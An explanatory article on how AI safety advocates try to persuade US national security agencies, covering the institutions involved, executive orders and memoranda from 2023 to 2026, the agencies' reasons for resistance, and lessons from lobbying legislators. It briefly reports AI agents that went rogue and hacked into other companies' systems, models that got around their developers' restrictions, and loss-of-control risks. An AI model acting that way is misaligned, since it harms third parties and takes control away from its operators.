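# Advocating AI safety to unreceptive national security agencies

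## The agencies, the advocates and how relations between them changed

AI safety advocacy is the effort to get governments to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. National security agencies are among the harder audiences to persuade. The term covers defence departments, the armed services, intelligence agencies, and the White House or cabinet staff who direct them. These bodies buy AI, use it in war and espionage, and increasingly influence how companies release it to everyone else. Many of their officials think falling behind China is the greater danger, and many object on principle to outsiders limiting their tools. Most of the publicly documented attempts to persuade them are American and date from 2023 to December 2026.

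### What the advocates want

The advocates are a loose group that includes think tanks such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, campaign organisations such as the Alliance for Secure AI Action in the United States, academic researchers and some employees of the AI companies. They are mostly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Misuse means that a person uses AI to do serious harm. The usual example is a terrorist group using a model to help make a chemical or biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Partial losses of control have already happened. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, reported that their AI agents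 (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. A complete loss of control, in which nobody can stop the system, remains hypothetical, and some experts think it will never happen. Security agencies have much more experience with terrorists than with software that disobeys its operators.

Most requests to government follow from these two worries. Advocates want officials to test frontier models before release, and companies to disclose their own test results and let independent auditors in. They ask defence departments for thorough testing before a system is deployed, human control over decisions to use force, and limits on domestic surveillance. Some go much further and want governments to slow AI development as a whole.

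Advocates can also make smaller requests that a government with no interest in AI safety might still grant for its own reasons. *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, by Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests several: support for protective technology such as vaccines, better government capacity to track what AI can do, and preparation for a crisis such as a wave of AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure. Whittlestone adds that each proposal must genuinely serve the government's own goal, and that advocates should not disguise safety measures as something else.

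### Who decides in Washington

The defence department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025, is the largest of the agencies. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the officials directly below him set policy for the whole department. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services buy and operate much of the equipment, so the effect of a rule made at the top still depends on many decisions further down.

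The intelligence agencies answer in part to the director of national intelligence, who coordinates them. Jay Clayton holds that post, and in October 2026 President Trump also made him the administration's "AI czar". The most important agency here is the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the defence department that intercepts foreign communications and helps defend government networks. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the NSA has been responsible since June 2026 for deciding which AI models are powerful enough to call for government review.

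White House staff try to settle disputes among all these bodies. Clayton chairs a task force known as the Super Intelligence Force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes two camps in the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Michael and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. An official in Michael's position may be a veto point, a person whose objection can stop a measure, so an advocate who has won over the Treasury may still need to win over the Pentagon.

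The government's main testers of frontier models work in a small civilian office of the Commerce Department. The office began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

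Which congressional committee handles a proposal depends on the agency it concerns. Proposals about military AI usually go to the House and Senate armed services committees, which write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Proposals about CAISI go to the committees that oversee science and commerce.

### The instruments

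A safety requirement can take five legal forms, which differ chiefly in who can make them and who can undo them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Agencies, and companies where the text covers them | Congress repeals it, a time limit runs out, or a court strikes it down | The NDAA |
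| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies | Any president revokes it | Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on government review of frontier models |
| Presidential memorandum | The president | The agencies it addresses, sometimes in secret | Any president replaces it | NSPM-11, which replaced President Biden's NSM-25 on AI in defence and intelligence |
| Department directive | The secretary or deputy secretary | The department's own staff and forces | The department rewrites it | Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems |
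| Contract | An agency and a supplier | Those two parties | It expires, or one side ends it under its terms | A Pentagon agreement to use a company's AI model |

A president can issue an executive order in a day, but the order gives agencies no money or power that Congress has not already granted. Under the closing provisions of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which are typical, agencies must carry out the order within existing law and available funds, and nobody can go to court to enforce it. An advocate who wins an executive order has therefore won an instruction from the president to other officials, which the next president may cancel. Biden's main order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on Inauguration Day 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to CounselStack's copy of the US Code.

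CAISI has the same weakness, because the executive branch created it too. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the office in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would prevent a president from abolishing the office alone, though it would not guarantee good leadership or honest reports.

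### The receptive period, 2023 and 2024

For about a year and a half, advocates found governments unusually willing to listen, most clearly in Britain. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, made much of their case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. The government published its risk analysis the same day, with an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak said companies should not be left "marking their own homework" and announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test new models. He also ruled out a rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

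A week later Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control" as sources of possibly catastrophic harm, and called for safety testing and more openness from developers. The British chair recorded in *Safety Testing* (2023) that a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed to work on testing with ten AI developers and technology companies. The Institute for Government (2023) noted complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks".

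US President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 at the same time, on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. The Commerce Department then set up its own AI Safety Institute, which made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In October 2024 Biden extended the policy to defence and intelligence with the memorandum NSM-25.

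Sunak's institute and the American one had no power to block a model, and companies took part in their testing by choice. The Bletchley signatories wrote about schools, hospitals, housing and cybersecurity, but did not mention military use of AI. The advocates' success there was with heads of government and technology ministries, so it is weak evidence of how a defence department would have answered the same arguments.

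### The reversal of 2025

Trump's return to office ended the receptive period in Washington within days. Executive Order 14179, signed on 23 January 2025, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies had to review everything done under Biden's AI order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy.

In February Vice President JD Vance went to Paris for the successor to the Bletchley summit, which the French hosts had renamed the AI Action Summit. "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," he told the delegates (CyberScoop, 2025). He added that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). Whittlestone suggests that the change between the two summits may have come from new governments, more urgent business, or a sharper sense of competition.

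In July the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, which presented AI as a race for global dominance and proposed removing regulations that slowed American companies. But the plan also called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. It assigned this work to CAISI, together with the developers, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, listed that passage first among the plan's promising recommendations in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025). Testing for risks from cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction continued as security work, although the word "safety" had gone out of favour.

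In December 2025, Trump still described Biden's policy in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### Official concern returns, in part

Six months later Trump signed an order on the review of frontier models. Klare traces the change to several causes. Models had got around their developers' restrictions. Anthropic had revealed that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in computer code, raising the prospect that attackers would use such a model to break into sensitive systems. The Pentagon had also fallen out with Anthropic over the company's attempt to limit military uses of its AI. That quarrel led Hegseth to declare the company a supply-chain risk (a finding that a supplier endangers security, which restricts its use in federal work).

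In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated the older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In early June the president asked companies, in Executive Order 14409, to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, and then issued the memorandum NSPM-11.

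It is doubtful how much credit the advocates can take for this. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, had said in February that the political winds had "shifted in our direction", and he attributed this mostly to the models' growing capabilities. Officials also did not mean quite the same thing by caution as the advocates did. The June memorandum requires testing of military AI and forbids unlawful surveillance of Americans, both of which advocates had wanted. But it also lets the government drop suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy, which Klare reads as a way to stop companies from imposing limits as Anthropic had tried to do. On that point, the administration was guarding against a contractor that many advocates had sided with.

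### Mixed signals in autumn 2026

Since then the signs have been mixed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on independent audits and internal controls. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of respondents feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good.

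The task force followed in October, with 120 days to finish. Kupor defended the preference for voluntary measures in an interview with Curi, arguing that fixed rules would rest on a "static set of knowledge" and have unintended consequences. He and other officials also believe that, under securities law, audits and reports to company boards carry consequences serious enough to rival ordinary government oversight. They have a point, since directors of a listed company who ignore a damning audit may face shareholder lawsuits. The threat is weaker where the auditor's terms are vague or the findings stay private.

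Although much depended on CAISI, it lacked stable leadership. In April the administration had hired a director and dismissed him within days; his successor resigned after a few months, and by November the office still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its test reports, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Some of its officials had begun reporting informally to the White House. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that some critics feared political staff might alter or bury inconvenient findings, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the office more money and attention. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that a White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

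In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic set deadlines for the accord. They agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, Stan reports, and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish.

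## Why security agencies resist AI safety proposals

An official can reject a safety proposal for several unrelated reasons, and a response that addresses one may be useless against another. More evidence of danger does little to help an official who already accepts the danger but cannot get the proposal past a superior, and a better spokesman is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks China will use any delay to pull ahead. Advocates can often tell which obstacle they face from the questions officials ask in meetings and the documents they write.

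### The fear of falling behind China

Many officials think delay is the greater danger. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers and operators intend. Hegseth acknowledged that badly aligned AI was risky but ranked that risk lower.

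In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, breaks the reasoning behind such comparisons into three premises in order to attack them. The strongest version of the argument runs roughly as follows.

Moving fast now can create a lasting lead in AI. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, American export controls keep the best chips out of China, and customers who have built their work around one company's models find it hard to switch. AI also helps to build better AI, so a lead may grow. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie think tank who writes about AI politics, takes this possibility seriously in a ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*. He considers frontier development one of the few things that the United States does much better than China. A slowdown would weaken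 that advantage while China's advantages in other areas kept growing.

The argument also assumes that safety rules slow development enough to matter. Compliance takes money and staff away from building AI, reviews delay releases in a field where a few months is a long time, and founders and investors may leave for countries with fewer rules.

Finally, being first must improve security more than hasty deployment harms it. Abiri traces this idea to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who wrote in 1968 that a much stronger side can get its way without fighting and that a much weaker one would be foolish to fight. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team defending American strategy argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk, and that adopting an imperfect strategy now was better than waiting for a perfect one.

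Abiri rejects all of this, partly because leads do not last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Knowledge spreads through openly released models and through researchers who change jobs, and costs fall so fast that latecomers can catch up cheaply.

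Rules don't always slow an industry down, either. After reforms that brought fixed deadlines and more resources, the American drug regulator's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, so American companies' Chinese rivals do face regulation. As for security, a rival that catches up within months gains the same dangerous capabilities, and the hazards of hurried release remain. Abiri expects those hazards to grow from disinformation and cyberattacks to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody controls.

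The rebuttal is uneven. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months. Abiri cites the delay to show that China does regulate AI, but an American official could cite it as proof that reviews are slow. The comparison of models ends in early 2025, and in 2026 Leicht described the United States as "so far ahead" because of its chips. Much of the evidence that rules need not slow anyone down comes from finance, medicine and car manufacturing. An agency may also want speed only to avoid falling behind, even if it has no hope of a lasting lead, and if rivals can close a gap within months, a delay of a few months is enough to leave it behind. Abiri's point about shared danger is harder to dismiss, since it requires no goodwill towards China.

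Officials who raise this objection ask whether China would accept the same rule, and they measure progress in days. Hegseth, for example, wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. An advocate may only need to convince the official that a particular test takes little time, or that a failure without it would cause a longer delay, rather than win the whole argument about the race with China.

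Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, wants the United States to dominate its competition with China but still argues for caution. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), he separates that competition from the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. He says that nobody can win the race to AGI, "only survive" it, and that confusing the two invites catastrophe.

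### Missions and careers that reward adoption

Some resistance comes from how agencies see their own missions, and would exist even if China had no AI industry. Allison and Halperin (1972), in *Bureaucratic Politics*, treated foreign policy as the outcome of bargaining among officials who each see an issue from their own position. Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon, also wrote of an organisation's "essence", the dominant view among its members of its mission and the capabilities it needs. Agencies tend to welcome whatever strengthens that essence and neglect the rest. For an armed service the essence is usually some form of combat, so it will tend to favour a faster targeting system over an office that tells commanders to wait for more tests.

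Budgets and promotions can also encourage resistance. Under Hegseth's strategy, the department's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. A manager who delays a system for more tests will look worse on those measures, and nobody can count the accidents those tests might prevent. Hegseth also told an audience at SpaceX that the department would treat barriers to AI, including testing, as "operational risks". He promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A tester who heard that speech would have reason to hesitate before raising a doubt.

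The impatience is understandable. Even Beall, who wants to fund alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, complains that bureaucratic barriers keep AI from American forces and says work that took years must take months.

An official facing this obstacle typically agrees with everything and then asks who would take responsibility for the delay. Better arguments about AI will not help that person much. It would help if superiors changed what they measure, or if they gave an order so that the official did not have to defend the choice.

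### Dislike of outside direction

James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who studied government agencies, divided their staff into operators, who do the basic work, managers, who supervise them, and executives, who run the agency. *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) summarises his view that executives guard their organisation's turf and seek to preserve its autonomy. They may therefore oppose even a limit they could easily work within, because accepting it would make it easier for outsiders to impose another.

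Security agencies also resist on principle, because Congress can question a defence secretary and voters can remove the president who appointed him, but neither has similar power over a software supplier or a campaign group. A commander needs to know that a tool will work during a lawful operation that its maker dislikes. Hegseth's insistence that AI contracts permit "any lawful use" follows from this, though it leaves open who decides what is lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* lists the AI company, the executive branch by its own reading, the courts and Congress as candidates, and finds the question unsettled.

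Officials may accept safety requirements from their own side that they would refuse from someone else. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Biden had relied on a civilian body for testing, while NSPM-11 brought testing in-house and made assurance a contract term. Yet the memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust in unexpected conditions, steerable to the commander's intent and controllable, which is close to what many advocates had asked for.

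An advocate can find out whether authorship is the problem by asking whether the department would accept the same requirement if its own staff had written it. If it would, the advocate may have to give up credit for it.

### Secrecy and clearances

Outsiders have to argue without all the facts because some of them are classified. Hegseth's strategy refers to special projects in classified annexes, and the government uses a classified test to decide which models fall under Executive Order 14409. Officials have good reasons for some of this secrecy, because details of how a model broke into a network would help the next attacker.

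Secrecy makes resistance hard to interpret. When an official says "we have looked at that", someone without a security clearance cannot tell whether the agency has solved the problem or wants to end the conversation. Officials may also discount advice from people who have not seen the intelligence. Secrecy can also hide the danger from the people who should act on it. Beall wanted classified tests for weaponisation and loss of control partly so that members of Congress could judge the evidence for themselves.

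Removing this obstacle requires access to the results, which more public argument will not provide. An expert with a clearance or a congressional committee could read them, or the public could read an unclassified summary that officials are willing to vouch for.

### Rivalry over who leads

Almost any proposal makes one office stronger than another. Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* is about this kind of competition. According to its publisher, Brookings, what looks like an orchestrated policy may be "a shaky compromise between rival elements" within the government.

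The Commerce Department, the NSA and the Treasury all had a claim to AI oversight in 2026, in addition to the factions within the White House. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the Treasury got its role largely by accident, after banks alarmed by the prospect of AI-assisted cyberattacks contacted the department "and things spiraled from there".

Rivalry between offices is probably the problem when officials' comments on a draft are mostly about who chairs the meetings, receives the reports and holds the budget, rather than what the draft requires. Evidence about safety won't resolve this. Either a superior has to decide who leads, or the proposal has to give the rival office a role it can accept. An advocate who works through one office can expect opposition from that office's rivals.

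### An unfamiliar and distant failure

Loss of control of AI involves no foreign enemy, so it fits badly into the way security agencies plan. Beall compares the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he attributes to a failure of imagination rather than a lack of data or technical expertise.

Beall says that until recently, many AI safety advocates considered it dangerous to discuss AGI with Washington at all, because they feared officials would respond by speeding up its development. He thinks this silence is one reason many people there were unaware that AGI might arrive soon, or discounted the possibility.

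Officials who cannot picture a loss of control over AI tend to replace it with a failure they can picture, such as Chinese hacking or a malfunction that engineers will fix. A documented failure in a system like their own would change this. Leicht doubts that such failures will escalate gradually, because most loss-of-control events serious enough to make officials act would already be catastrophes. But smaller ones have happened. Leicht cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case in which a developer lost control of a model it was using internally.

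### The Biden label and distrust of the messenger

A proposal can also fail because of who supported it before. When Biden's national security adviser announced NSM-25, he said the United States had to compete vigorously in an "age of strategic competition" (Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). Trump replaced the memorandum, even though little in that language would have offended his administration.

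In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025), Leicht offered an explanation for both the Biden label and the distrust of those who brought the message. Leicht argued that AI safety advocates succeeded in 2023 by shaping politicians' first encounter with AI. Leaders such as Sunak knew they understood little about AI and good explanations were scarce, so experts who could explain it were able to add their own warnings and policies. That approach worked only once. By 2025 politicians knew more about AI, and overestimated how much they knew, so they felt less need for experts' help.

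The experts also no longer looked neutral. Many had publicly taken sides over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier-model safety that the governor vetoed in 2024, and an aide could quickly find out which side. Leicht describes how a politician who hears a clever new case for a policy reflexively wonders whether the other party wanted the same thing last year. Opponents who call advocates "doomers" encourage that suspicion. Warnings from company executives, meanwhile, can look like salesmanship. Abiri documents how OpenAI and Google invoked competition with China while asking the federal government to free them from state regulation.

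Without first impressions and neutral experts, advocates needed ordinary political leverage, and Leicht found three kinds missing. The first was public support. People told pollsters that they favoured safety rules, but did not rank AI safety among the issues they cared about most. The second was a party platform. Republicans opposed AI safety because they associated it with Democrats, while Democrats cared too little about it to campaign on it. The third was what Leicht calls "Secret Congress", the bipartisan lawmaking that succeeds because it gets little public attention. It suits measures that need little money and carry little political risk, but AI safety seemed to need a lot of money and to carry the risk of appearing to slow the race with China.

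Leicht therefore expected little from renaming AI safety "AI security", because officials would recognise the same people making the same demands. A new name could work only if advocates dropped some demands that Republicans disliked, and Leicht saw little discussion of which ones to drop. Officials who ask who funds an organisation, or who its staff used to work for, are showing this kind of distrust, and a better briefing paper will not remove it.

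### Leicht's account after the events of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would largely have left AI companies alone. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April (GZERO Media, *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, 2026), and less than two months later Trump signed the order on government review.

The three levers play little part in Leicht's own explanation of the change, which is that the model's hacking ability frightened senior officials, including Bessent and Wiles. This new capability in effect gave them another first impression of AI, so the age of first impressions was not over, although advocates no longer controlled those impressions. Leicht had also warned in 2025 that the first serious wake-up call might be a catastrophe, but in this case it was a company's announcement.

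The form of the response fits the original diagnosis better. Leicht told ChinaTalk that officials overreacted because nobody had built up expertise or procedures beforehand, so they had no modest option ready. They also designed the system around the one danger that had alarmed them. Early access for defenders makes sense when they can use a model to repair software before attackers get the model, but it makes little sense for a model that can design pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against all of them in the meantime. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objected that tighter control of models could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while doing little to repair vulnerable systems.

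Public support has grown since 2025, but Leicht has become warier of relying on it. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* argued in April 2026 that once an AI issue becomes prominent, politicians fit it into fights they were already having. Senator Bernie Sanders made it part of a case against corporations, and Hegseth made it part of a culture war against Anthropic's chief executive. Policies that need technical precision suffer as a result. It is also unclear how much pressure the public will exert. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a multi-country study, found that political messages about AI's economic effects shifted people's policy views as intended but made them less engaged in political action. The study dealt with automation, not catastrophe, so it is only suggestive here.

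Secret Congress may have been the most promising of the three. Obernolte's CAISI bill was cheap and narrow, and it passed committee but has not yet become law.

### Disbelief, other priorities or no authority

Any of these obstacles can lead to the same polite refusal. Before choosing a method, an advocate needs to know whether the official doubts the danger, accepts it but cares more about something else, or accepts it but lacks the power to act.

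Officials who do not believe in the risk say AI is ordinary software, or that a frightening test result came from an artificial set-up. It helps to ask what evidence would change their minds. Someone who names a particular demonstration may be open to persuasion, while someone who says nothing would is probably objecting to the policy or the messenger. Leicht thinks the alarm over cyberattacks has made this kind of disbelief easier to overcome. Officials who accept that one danger is real can more easily accept another, though it is unclear how many have gone on to do so.

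Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment makes him a clear example, at least on paper, of an official who believes the risk is real but puts other priorities first. More evidence that models can misbehave would not change his position, because he has already allowed for some misbehaviour. He would need a reason to rank the risks differently, such as evidence that unreliable AI would lose battles, or a safeguard that takes almost no time. Advocates can ask such an official how many weeks of delay or how much lost capability would be acceptable, since a definite figure gives both sides something to negotiate over.

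People who believe in the risk but lack the authority to act on it seem more promising, and advocates can waste a great deal of time on them. Beall reports that many of the people he talks to in Congress, in industry and in both the Biden and Trump administrations tell him, "There's nothing we can do to stop this." Some of them are surely right that their jobs don't give them enough power. Others do have real power, since members of Congress can hold hearings and write laws, and their helplessness may be closer to fatalism or a reluctance to risk political capital.

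Advocates can test whether an official is held back only by a lack of authority by asking for something small that is within the official's power. A programme manager who cannot delay a deployment can still say whose signature would be needed, pass a memo upwards or suggest wording that the legal office would accept. Officials who believe in the danger will often do at least one of these. An official who has done none of them after two or three meetings probably has doubts or other priorities, even if the conversations were sympathetic.

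## Getting a hearing: briefings, messengers and staff inside government

An advocate can put such questions only to officials who agree to meet, and few people in a defence department will have asked for a meeting. The two fullest accounts of how to get meetings describe work with legislatures. Akash Wasil approached congressional staff in 2023 while working for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has been briefing British parliamentarians since late 2024. Much of their method would probably work in a security agency too, but their success rates are a poor guide to what would happen there.

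### Getting the first meetings

Wasil had little policy experience. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, reports that he first consulted 10 to 20 people working on AI governance. Most people he asked in the field had never spoken to congressional staff, and one prominent figure told him not to try. He then sent a short email to staff who handled technology policy, saying where he worked and that he was preparing a response to a government consultation on AI. In May and June 2023 he held about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, and some with think tanks and executive agencies.

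He mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. Junior staff seldom decide anything alone, but senior people often rely on them for subjects they have no time to learn themselves.

ControlAI also started without contacts. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with UK parliamentarians, first looked for those with a known interest in AI. That was slow, and cold emails worked better than expected. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes briefings for more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Eight further meetings were with staff alone. When people didn't reply, García Martínez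 assumed their inboxes were full and kept writing politely, and says nobody got angry. García Martínez also tried to end each meeting by asking whether a colleague might be interested, and requested an introduction if that person was hard to reach.

The people who are easiest to meet may have little power. In the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a reader who had worked in Washington warned that offices hire many staff for their skill at pretending to listen. Wasil agreed that committees matter a great deal to anyone promoting a particular bill. An advocate concerned with military AI should therefore prioritize armed services committee staff, even if other offices reply faster.

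Finding the right person in an agency is harder, because outsiders often can't tell which office is drafting a rule. Someone who recently left the department may know which office it is and whose objection stopped the last attempt. Committee staff who regularly question the department are also good people to ask.

### The meeting and what comes after it

Wasil usually began by asking whether the staff had questions, but they usually preferred him to start. He introduced his organisation, outlined some ideas for regulation and then let them respond. Some asked about extinction, and others about deepfakes or how to regulate without losing to China.

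ControlAI's briefings lasted about 45 minutes, usually with two of its employees. García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly through occasional use of chatbots. One parliamentary staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The briefings therefore had to explain the basics without jargon, in words a parliamentarian could repeat to a constituent. García Martínez tried out new arguments on parliamentary staff first, because they asked more questions and said frankly what they hadn't understood.

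In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recounts that a parliamentarian interrupted one explanation halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Since then, the briefings have covered possible next steps much earlier. Wasil had the same problem when people kept asking for draft legislation and he had none. In hindsight, he would also have brought a printed one-page summary from the beginning and made his consultation response, which ran to more than twenty pages, much shorter. García Martínez brought newspaper articles, and parliamentarians often asked to keep them.

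The best thing to leave with an agency official is probably one unclassified page with the exact wording proposed for a directive or contract. The official can then forward it to a lawyer or a superior without having to reconstruct the argument.

Wasil sent his finished consultation response to everyone he had met, and a personal message to those who had shown real interest. He and García Martínez learned to discount politeness, since lawmakers and their staff rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. They looked for actions that took some effort, such as introducing a colleague, sharing a draft or offering to host an event. Only a minority of Wasil's contacts did any of these things, but he thinks most of his impact came through them.

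Wasil later revised his advice. Officials had largely accepted that AI mattered to national security, so he saw less point in making that case. He recommended explaining specific dangers, especially misaligned AI, and bringing requests written for a particular agency. He came to regret that in 2023 he had mentioned loss of control only as one item in a longer list.

### What one in three means for a plan

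About one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had briefed by May 2025 publicly backed its statement, which cites the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The campaigners had heard early on that nobody would sign a statement that used the word "extinction".

At that rate, 50 supporters would take about 150 briefings. With two advisers at each 45-minute briefing, that is 225 hours of staff time, plus preparation, which a small team can manage. But the rate covers only people who agreed to a meeting. If one in five of those approached agreed, 50 supporters would take 750 approaches, more than there are MPs. The sample is also small. One-third of 70 is about 23 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of roughly 22% to 45%.

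Early results may also understate what a campaign can achieve later. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and growth was then steady until there were 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, who saw less risk in joining people they already trusted. The campaign had about 23 supporters after García Martínez had given roughly 70 first briefings. By February 2026, after 140 first briefings, it had more than 100. Part of that increase was due to other developments in the same period, including a scandal over sexualised deepfakes and thousands of emails from constituents.

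*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed evaluation. Both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft before publication. They report that the campaign had 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, and that just under half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. That would account for about 80 signatures, so more than 40 people probably signed without a meeting to persuade them.

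The evaluation compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for recruitment speed. The ranking depends on which legislators one counts, because 32 of the 125 signatories sat in the devolved legislatures and only about half of the rest were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it had well-connected leaders and a public that already largely agreed with it.

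Wasil's results suggest lower expectations for Washington. About 10% of the offices he visited were considering introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. He identified about four staff members, three Democrats and one Republican, who both cared a great deal about extinction risk and could help move a bill, or one for every 12 to 18 meetings. If every meeting has the same chance of turning up such a person, an advocate who gives up after ten has roughly even odds of having found nobody.

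Those meetings took place in the unusually receptive months of 2023, but Washington is still accessible. ControlAI's American team, little more than one full-time person, met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices in about nine months, according to lgonza. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) states that the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries by March 2026. Meetings don't guarantee legislation, however. The Center for AI Policy, which Wasil helped to set up, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got its edits into three draft bills before its funding ran out.

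### Why lawmakers' support may not carry over

In a parliamentary campaign, each new signature helps even if many other people have refused. A department, however, usually needs several offices to agree before it changes a rule, and any one of them may be able to block the change. If five offices must approve a proposal and each has an independent one-in-three chance of doing so, the chance that all five approve is one in 243. The true odds could be much better, because officials influence one another and an order from the secretary can bring every office into line. Still, an advocate in a department should usually spend more time on the few people who can block the measure and less on briefing widely.

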